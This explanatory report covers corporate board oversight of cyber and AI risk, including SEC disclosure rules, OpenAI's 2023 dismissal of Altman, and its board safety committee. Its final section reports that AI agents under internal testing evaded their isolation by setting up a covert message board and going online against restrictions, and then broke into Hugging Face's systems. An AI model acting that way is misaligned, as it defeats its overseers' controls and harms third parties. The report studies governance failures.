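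Outsiders can't count the incidents that executives judged immaterial and never reported. A low number of reports could mean good security, a high threshold for materiality, or attacks that no one has noticed yet. Hackers were inside SolarWinds's systems for nearly two years before the company discovered the breach.

### Standard wording and real changes

Companies' annual descriptions of board oversight seem to have grown alike. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five financial trade associations told the SEC of a "notable convergence" in how companies describe their security processes, reporting lines and governance. The associations gave no figure for how much of the text is standard, and they want the SEC to repeal the requirement. Their observation is still plausible, because every company has to answer the same question and a lawyer with many clients has good reason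 to reuse an answer that has caused no trouble.

The associations suggested two causes. Companies copy one another's wording, and some also adopt internal processes that fit the rule. If they are right about the second, the rule has changed what companies do as well as what they write. Critics of the rule object to this. BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that Mark Uyeda, a commissioner who voted against the rule, wants to simplify the descriptions to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". The associations similarly warned that companies might adopt practices that do not suit their security needs. That could happen at a bank with a mature security programme, but at a company like SolarWinds, having to describe the committee's work every year might have been enough to prompt a second briefing.

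There is little direct evidence that boards behave differently because of the rule. The associations' remark is a suggestion from an interested party. Companies disclose that briefings take place but not what came of them, so the filings cannot show whether directors ask better questions or hear about weaknesses sooner. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because nearly all companies came under the rule at about the same time, when boards were already paying more attention to cyberattacks. Smaller companies had until June 2024 to start reporting incidents, but those extra months are too few to compare boards.

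### One company's description

Apple's annual report for its 2024 financial year was its first under the rule. Most of the cybersecurity section is about management, including the work of the information security team and the long experience of the executive who leads it. In a much shorter passage about the board, Apple says the audit and finance committee helps the board oversee cybersecurity. The committee regularly discusses the risks with managers, including the head of information security, the general counsel and the head of internal audit, and receives updates on incidents as necessary. Its chair reports to the full board.

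This disclosure shows that Apple's board has a committee and procedure of this kind, which Blue Bell's board lacked. It also shows that the head of information security speaks to the committee directly, whereas some British boards heard from theirs only through other executives.

But Apple does not explain how often "regularly" is, or who decides when an update is necessary. It describes the security chief's credentials because the rule requires companies to disclose managers' expertise. The section contains nothing comparable about the directors, whose expertise the SEC decided not to make companies disclose. It also doesn't say what the committee did with the information it received, so the description could fit directors who question every answer or directors who only listen. Shareholders who want to know more have to use their right to inspect a company's books and records, which those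 at Blue Bell, Boeing and Marriott did only after a disaster.

In the same report's list of risks, Apple also warns that new technologies such as AI features can expose users to harmful or inaccurate content. Apple does not assign that risk to any committee in the cybersecurity section, and the rule did not require it to.

### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

Specific claims can turn out to be false, which gives companies a reason to keep these descriptions vague. The SEC's case against SolarWinds strengthened that reason. In October 2023 the agency sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud, but did not sue any of the directors. It alleged that from the company's stock market listing in 2018 until it disclosed a cyberattack in December 2020, SolarWinds and Brown overstated the quality of the company's security and understated its risks.

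Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He held that SolarWinds had adequately warned investors about the danger of cyberattacks, although the SEC had called the warnings generic. He rejected the agency's argument that poor security breached the law on internal accounting controls. He also dismissed its claims about how the company described the attack just after discovering it, because he found that they relied on hindsight and speculation. The surviving fraud claims concerned the security statement on SolarWinds's website, which is also central to Arlen's theory of directors' liability.

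The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025, but that November the SEC dropped the case permanently. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. As a result, no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent.

In October 2024, the SEC fined four other companies in separate settlements over what they had told investors about the same hacking campaign. One of them, Unisys, had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that hackers had already entered its systems. According to Compliance Hub, the SEC's penalties in cybersecurity disclosure cases total over $8 million, a small sum for large companies.

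For a company's lawyers, the safest filing is probably one that warns of every danger, does not present a past event as a mere possibility, and describes the company's precautions in general terms. In SolarWinds, specific assurances carried more legal risk than broad warnings, at least until the SEC abandoned the case. Treating disclosures this way is a reasonable protection against fraud, but it also discourages companies from giving the detail that would let outsiders judge a board.

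### A rule under attack

The 2023 rule remained in force in late 2026, though the SEC has become more sympathetic to its opponents. The five financial associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to end the four-day incident report. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman invited comments on all of Regulation S-K, which includes the annual description of board oversight (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). In response, the associations asked the SEC in April to repeal the annual description too. They were still campaigning in June, according to *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026).

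Critics object that the annual description singles out one risk among many, takes staff away from security work and gives attackers a guide to a company's defences. For example, hackers could impersonate an officer whose role a company has disclosed. The argument about attackers fits poorly with the complaint about standard wording, since text too uniform to inform investors should not tell attackers much either, unless the two groups need different details. The complaint that the description duplicates other reporting is stronger, but mainly for banks and other heavily regulated companies. Banks already report to their supervisors in confidence, whereas a hotel group or a software company may have no such supervisor.

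The SEC proposed large changes to Regulation S-K's executive pay rules on 13 November 2026. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list the cybersecurity provision among those it would amend. Fully repealing the cybersecurity rules would be slow because it would require a formal rulemaking, and RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* suggested that weaker enforcement or a narrower scope might come first. Some companies might then spend less on overseeing security. In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) reported that lawyers still expected the agency to scrutinize what companies disclosed.

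### How many companies name AI as a risk

The longest series of counts comes from The Conference Board, a business research group that examines the annual reports of S&P 500 companies. The share that disclosed AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). For 2025, The Conference Board (2025) first reported 72%, using annual reports available by 15 August. Its later release, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, gave 83% as of December 2025. Most large companies file their annual reports early in the year, so late filings alone can hardly explain the rise of eleven percentage points, and the researchers may also have changed how they counted.

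The Conference Board defines AI broadly, including robotics and automation as well as language models, so its count can include companies that don't use chatbots. Stricter definitions give lower figures. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) counted only the Fortune 100 companies that gave AI its own risk factor. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites a finding by Maastricht University researchers that 43% of companies mentioned AI among their risk factors in 2024, seven times the share in 2022. It also cites The Autonomy Institute's count of AI warnings that companies had added or expanded in 2025.

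Counts of board oversight come mainly from proxy statements, the documents that companies send shareholders before the annual meeting. ISS-Corporate, part of a firm that advises investors on how to vote, counted S&P 500 and Russell 3000 companies that disclosed board oversight of AI. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), its parent, later reviewed more than 3,000 companies, as Morrison (2026), in *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*, reported. The most recent results are:

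| What researchers counted | Companies | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI risk, broadly defined (The Conference Board) | S&P 500 | December 2025 | 83% |
| New or expanded AI warnings (Autonomy) | 503 filings, S&P 500 | 2025 | 76% |
| AI as a separate risk factor (EY) | Fortune 100 | 2025 | 36% |
| Board oversight of AI (ISS-Corporate) | S&P 500 | 2025 | 22% |
| Board oversight of AI (ISS-Corporate) | Russell 3000 | 2025 | 6% |
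| Some board-level oversight of AI (ISS, in Morrison) | More than 3,000 | Reported April 2026 | 245 companies, about 8% |

At least 61% of S&P 500 companies warned about AI without describing how the board oversaw it, if the count of companies that gave warnings is comparable with the count that described oversight. Boards that assigned AI to a committee often chose a familiar one, the audit committee. EY found that it had the job at 44% of the Fortune 100 companies that disclosed such an assignment, but that other committees were more likely than the audit committee to have the responsibility written into their charters.

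### The advisory committee's recommendation

In late 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors' views, tried to narrow this gap. Its draft of 18 November drew partly on a 2024 report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California's business school, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025). The committee asked the SEC to "integrate AI disclosure guidance as part of existing disclosure items" (quoted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, 2025). It named four items in Regulation S-K: those on a company's business, its legal proceedings, management's discussion of its results, and its cybersecurity, the last of which already covers board oversight.

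The committee complained of a "lack of consistency" in what companies disclosed about AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee wanted each company to define what it meant by AI, disclose how its board oversaw AI, and report material uses of AI inside the company and in consumer products. A definition would have made counts like those in the table easier to compare. The recommendations kept materiality as the test for disclosure, but Free Writings & Perspectives still called them fairly prescriptive.

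The committee adopted the recommendation on 4 December by fourteen votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Atkins had rejected it earlier in the meeting. He said companies already have to disclose their use of AI if it is material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* quoted him as saying that investors could rely on "our current principles-based rules". Another commissioner, Caroline Crenshaw, called the recommendation very helpful. It did not bind the agency, though, and The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) described it as unlikely to lead to rules or guidance.

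The committee had wanted the SEC to treat AI somewhat as it treats cyberattacks. The financial associations soon used his refusal to argue against the cybersecurity rule. In their April 2026 letter, they wrote that if general principles were enough for AI, the same reasoning applied to cybersecurity, and the SEC should repeal the specific rule.

Some large investors still want more than the principles give them. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Meeting Investor Expectations on AI* (2026) reported that EY spoke to the people who oversee companies for institutions that manage $55 trillion. EY then advised boards to consider disclosing which committee handles AI, what managers report to it and how directors are learning about the technology.

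### Silence and inactivity

Companies have different reasons for making each kind of disclosure, so the gap between 83% and 22% does not measure how many boards recognize a danger and do nothing. They must list material risks in their annual reports, and a 1995 statute protects many of their forecasts from lawsuits if they attach meaningful warnings. A warning about AI takes almost no effort and may help in court. The rules require companies to describe only the board's role in overseeing risk in general, so a description of its work on AI is mostly voluntary, and it gives a plaintiff claims to challenge.

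The SEC requires every listed company to describe its board's oversight of cyber risk. If it repealed the rule, fewer companies would probably do so, but that would not show that their directors had stopped discussing the subject. The low figure for AI may likewise reflect the lack of a disclosure rule.

Investors could still learn something from a company's silence. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers should assume the worst of any seller who stays silent. By that reasoning, a company whose board has a competent AI committee should want investors to know, especially when they are asking. The reasoning is weaker here because outsiders cannot easily check a description of oversight and a false one carries legal risk. Investors also have not clearly punished companies for omitting such a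 description.

Surveys give some idea of what companies do, whatever they disclose. The Conference Board surveyed 130 executives, mostly at listed American companies, and found that many companies had adopted AI principles and brought AI into their existing risk and oversight structures, though unevenly (Morrison 2026, *AI Governance*). Andrew Jones, who wrote The Conference Board's report, says many companies are still working out who should oversee AI and how problems should reach the people responsible. In the S&P 500 filings, 51% of companies disclosed technology skills among their directors, but under 3% disclosed AI expertise.

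Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* reports on the consultancy's survey of 772 directors and senior executives around the world. The 26% figure is weak evidence of neglect, because a board can oversee a risk responsibly without discussing it at every meeting, and the share of boards that give AI some attention is probably well above 26%. AI was on every board agenda at 63% of the organizations that reported high returns from it, compared with 13% of those that reported low returns. Protiviti takes this as a sign that regular oversight improves returns, but directors may simply spend more time on AI when it is making money. The findings are also more about profit than danger, since a board could discuss AI regularly without considering what could go wrong.

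Together, the surveys suggest that many boards have started to oversee AI without telling investors, while many others have not decided who is responsible for it. The gap between the two counts does not show how large either group is. Measuring them would require comparing the filings with board minutes or interviewing directors at companies that disclose nothing.

Most of the companies in these counts use AI but do not develop it. According to Fortune, the reputational risks they name include leaked data, invented answers, bias and competition, all of which can hurt the company. Frontier developers' models could also harm outsiders, but a rule that requires disclosure of what is material to shareholders would cover that harm only to the extent that it threatened the company. As private companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have not had to file annual reports. Apart from Anthropic's prospectus,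 outsiders have learned about their boards mainly from voluntary statements, leaks and lawsuits.

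## OpenAI in 2023: the board that dismissed its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Boeing's directors had postponed an investigation after a fatal crash, and SolarWinds's had gone 26 months without discussing security, but OpenAI's took one of the most drastic steps open to a board. Four days later they agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of those who had voted against him gave up their seats.

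### A board with no shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do more or less anything a person can) benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit company to raise money, and Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in it by 2023. The nonprofit's board kept legal control of the company. Investors did not elect any of the board's members, and a majority of the board could remove any director without warning.

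David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said in court in 2026 that a nonprofit, unlike an ordinary company, has no owners and that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. He said that one of their most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. In November 2023 the board had six members, so four votes made a majority. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, who was president and chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier that year and nobody had replaced them.

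This structure should have removed the usual incentive to discount danger. Shareholders may reject a worthwhile safeguard because their own losses are capped, but directors with a duty to humanity would count all of the expected harm and let the company fail if the danger were great enough. The board did not obviously lack expertise either, since it included one of the field's best-known scientists.

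But the structure changed only the directors' incentives. Microsoft and the other investors wanted a return. Many employees held stakes in the company and were about to sell some of them in a deal that valued it at $86 billion. Like any board, OpenAI's also depended on executives for information. McCauley testified that when she joined in 2018 she was "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist investor pressure, but said it could work only if the organization's leaders kept the board informed.

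### What the directors say they were not told

Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Several witnesses against Altman also had reasons to resent him or to want OpenAI to do badly. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, runs a rival company. But the witnesses testified under oath, and their accounts support one another.

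Toner had already said in 2024 that Altman withheld information from the board about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and misinformed it about the company's few formal safety processes. One of these processes was a review of new models by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft body separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft says that the joint body's procedures date from 2021 and that the body reviewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

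In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that this joint body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund.

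Murati described a similar episode among the executives, saying in recorded testimony that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the joint body's review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, and OpenAI announced it less than two weeks before the dismissal. Her testimony concerns what Altman told an executive, so it is only indirect evidence of what he told directors. Schizer, whom Musk's lawyers were paying, said that if the allegation was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe.

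Even an accurate report that a model had passed review would have given the directors limited assurance. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for *The Verge*, reports that Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

Altman denies that he was dishonest. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, and under cross-examination he acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion" with the directors.

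### The test in India

Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI had released GPT-4, and the test is the best-known thing the directors were not told about. People disagree about which model the chatbot used and who was to blame.

In February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different account in a June 2024 *New York Times* article, republished by the NZ Herald. He said some OpenAI employees believed that a version of Bing that Microsoft tested in India in 2022 contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint safety board's approval. He also said that when the safety board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, it did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw,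 a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model.

According to Windows Central's summary, Hagey also says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 without the joint body's approval. In *The New Yorker* in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz instead described the model as "an early version of ChatGPT". Madhyamam Online reported that, after their article appeared, Microsoft confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. This confirmation reverses Shaw's denial and makes GPT-4 by far the most likely model to have been tested.

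In most of these accounts, Microsoft bears the main responsibility for the release. Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice. Kokotajlo also faults the joint safety board for letting the wider release proceed.

The complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the directors about the test. According to the *New Yorker* article, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, McCauley was leaving a board meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident "was just kind of completely ignored". But Madhyamam Online also reports that OpenAI's leaders did not hear of the test when it happened, and it is unclear how much Altman knew by the time of that meeting.

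Whatever Altman knew, the incident showed that the board had no dependable way to learn that a safety procedure had failed. A partner had released a model without the required review, and an outside director found out only because an employee happened to speak to her. OpenAI's board had more expertise and better incentives than Blue Bell's, but both boards had this weakness.

### From 17 to 21 November

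Toner testified that the move to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about them for about a year. He confirmed in court that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". With colleagues' help, he had gathered about seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents, which he sent to the other directors as disappearing messages. Toner said the decision had "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

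Around noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. The board also removed Brockman as a director. Publicly, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, and gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision moments before the announcement. Murati became interim chief executive, and Brockman and three senior researchers resigned. Within hours Thrive Capital, which was about to buy employees' shares, suspended the purchase and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

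On Saturday, an internal memo attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communication", not "malfeasance", according to headlines on The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. Investors were already trying to get Altman reinstated.

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. McCauley testified that directors were hearing about calls in which the two men told employees there had been "an evil coup". Third Point, a hedge fund with a large holding in Microsoft, accused OpenAI's board of "stunningly poor governance". The directors chose not to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati as chief executive with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

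On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Some signed only after colleagues pleaded with them. Murati and Sutskever were among the signers, and Sutskever publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal.

The board gave in on Tuesday and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined him as chair, along with Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats. Altman and Taylor announced to the staff that the new board was admitting Microsoft as a non-voting observer, and Altman added that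 OpenAI had lost no employees or customers.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors had less experience with AI safety than their predecessors. Her concern is reasonable, since the company had replaced its chief scientist and a policy researcher on its board with people known mainly for running large organizations.

### What the outside review found

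As part of the deal, Altman accepted an outside investigation. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not a full report.

WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, not concern about the safety or security of products, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors' public statement had accurately described their reasons, and that they had expected the dismissal to ease problems in management and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They had acted quickly, without warning the main people affected, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.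 The lawyers found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the review also found the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

The new board declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman, gave Altman back his board seat and elected three more directors. It set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, tightened its policy on conflicts of interest and created new committees. The hotline partly fills the gap that the Indian test exposed.

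The review warrants some caution. Taylor and Summers had joined the board through the deal that restored Altman, who had discussed board candidates with Microsoft's chief executive. They chose the lawyers, received the findings and decided what to publish. Altman believed that all the directors who joined later had been briefed orally on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", according to the *New Yorker* passages that thezvi quotes. Even so, several findings did not serve Altman's interests, including that the old board's statement was accurate. The departing directors had also demanded an investigation themselves.

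Toner's explanation also centred on candour and oversight, and thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, calls it a false narrative that fear of AI drove the dismissal, spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to those who worry about AI. But some of what the directors say they were not told concerned safety reviews. They thought they could not rely on Altman to tell them if a model was about to cause a disaster, though they do not seem to have thought that any particular model was. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" when the stakes for safety were about to rise. A board has good reason to worry about whether it can trust its chief executive even if it has no objection to any product.

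### A verdict on the deadline

The 2026 trial did not settle whose account was right. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

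The case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so even a verdict on the merits might not have established whether Altman misled his directors. The testimony is still useful because it provides sworn accounts of matters that had reached the public mostly through leaks. OpenAI's own witnesses included Zico Kolter, a director since August 2024, who said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety.

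### Information, power or judgment

The board's failure has at least three possible explanations: it lacked information, it had legal power that it could not use, or it judged badly. Which explanation is right matters for other AI companies because each calls for a different remedy.

The explanation that boards lack information best fits the period before the autumn of 2023. The directors learned about India by chance, and about the missing approvals only later. By November, they had Sutskever's seventy pages, and their main complaint was the gaps in what Altman had told them. They still did not know how staff and investors would react, but they would hardly have learned that from more management reports.

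The speed of the reversal suggests that the board lacked usable power. No court or shareholder vote overruled the directors, and WilmerHale agreed that they had been entitled to act. But employees could leave, Microsoft could hire them, and Thrive could withhold the money they were expecting. Altman lacked controlling votes like Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta, but the willingness of staff to follow him gave him similar protection.

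Sutskever and Murati provide the best evidence for this explanation, because both thought Altman had been dishonest and both came to support his return. Sutskever testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati feared it would fall apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The directors' duty to the mission might have allowed them to let that happen. But many of the researchers would then have gone to Microsoft, whose board answers to shareholders. They would probably have kept building similar models there, so the danger would have remained and the directors would have lost their influence over it.

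The argument that the directors showed bad judgment rests mainly on how they carried out the dismissal. They held no full inquiry, which would have done little harm compared with what followed. They gave Microsoft almost no notice and appointed two chief executives in three days. Above all, they asked hundreds of employees to accept the loss of a popular leader, and perhaps of a great deal of money, with only one vague sentence of explanation.

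The directors had some reason for secrecy. By their account, Altman resisted oversight and misled colleagues. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that he had misled one director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implied criticism of OpenAI. If he had been warned, he might have split the majority of four. Lawyers had also advised the directors to limit what they said in public. These reasons justify keeping the plan quiet before the vote much better than they justify the board's silence afterwards, when Altman's allies were making their case to staff and reporters.

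Bad judgment probably explains why the board lost within days, but it is much less certain that a better-prepared board would have won. An outside inquiry with published findings might have persuaded some employees, and Boeing's directors had shown that a board can remove a chief executive in stages, taking the chairmanship first. But better preparation would not have changed how much employees stood to gain from the share sale or how much Microsoft had invested. People still dispute what drove the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). OpenAI has since turned its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit controls, so a future board with the same legal power to dismiss its chief executive would still need employees and investors to accept the decision.

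## OpenAI in 2026: the board's safety committee and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. A restructuring in October 2025 confirmed that a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release, a narrower power that should be easier to use because it doesn't require removing anybody. The committee's chair has testified that it formally requested delays to two releases. But in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face's systems, about six weeks after staff first saw signs of trouble. The public record does not show whether the committee knew of those signs.

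### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI originally proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because state attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After talks with both offices, OpenAI left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation. The attorneys general then dropped their objections in return for a list of commitments.

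Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it keeps a special class of shares. It can also remove them, but the agreement does not make that power exclusive. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, still called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

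On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule directly addresses the incentive problem Shavell described, because the limit on shareholders' losses no longer matters to a director who follows it.

The rule still allows directors to favour speed if they believe that slowing down would hand the lead to less careful rivals. That argument is based on the mission, even though it also suits investors. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The argument may be correct, but banning directors from considering profit will not help them test it.

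The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and even to halt a release, when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The agreement also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who heads a machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company. But he can attend all its board meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are given about safety.

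The agreement also requires the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Like the FTC's order on Facebook, the agreement gives one named company specific duties, so a public official can enforce them without first proving that a director acted in bad faith.

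### Who decides on a release

Altman and the executives under him make the first decision on whether to go ahead with a model, and the committee can then step in. OpenAI (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several departments, that assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership before that decision.

The safety committee's procedure dates from September 2024, when OpenAI made the group an independent committee of the board. Its first members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release. The committee also receives technical assessments and post-release reports, and can delay a launch until the company has addressed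 the committee's concerns.

This procedure has two weaknesses. First, most of the committee's information comes from the people whose decisions it reviews, and Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see does not help if managers tell neither board. Second, the briefings are tied to releases, so leaders may never have to present a model that OpenAI uses only for research, even though the committee's authority also covers the development of models.

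The company's written rules have a similar gap. Not For Private Gain (2026) compares OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, which covers models used inside the company, with its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking the newer framework, but that framework applies largely to models released to outsiders.

### Two formal requests for delay

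Kolter testified about the committee's record in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. In testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's questions, or its wish for more data before its final review, had ended up delaying the model. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

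Kolter gave two examples of a safety committee holding back something that managers wanted, which Zurn's Boeing opinion lacked. The informal delays may be even more encouraging, because they show that directors' follow-up questions delayed a product's release.

Still, Kolter was a witness for OpenAI describing his own work. His published testimony leaves out which models were delayed, for how long, and what the company changed in the meantime. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that its requests have been easy to grant. A short delay to a minor model would not show how executives would react if the committee tried to stop the company's most important release of the year when a competitor was about to launch.

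### What staff saw before the intrusion

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It set up many of the training runs so that its agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, could not communicate with each other or reach the internet. Some agents did both anyway. In July, during tests of hacking ability, agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for answers in the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

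The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No wider response; the significance was not understood |
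| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal software service | Staff opened a security incident, removed exposed credentials and began repairs |
| 7 July | The repairs seemed to have dealt with the problem | Staff resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems | OpenAI did not yet connect this with its own tests |
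| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network | Staff began stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | Investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |

The people who handled the outage had not seen the first signs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents might mean. They treated the outage as an ordinary security fault. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the agents' messages, but by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet.

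The advice of 27 June is harder to excuse. Pausing an internal test would have delayed researchers somewhat without affecting customers, so even a modest chance of serious trouble would have justified a pause. The advice can reasonably be defended on the grounds that nobody outside the company had yet come to harm, OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and models often try odd shortcuts. One employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". People who have seen many harmless incidents have some reason to discount the next one, but these incidents also showed that the controls kept failing.

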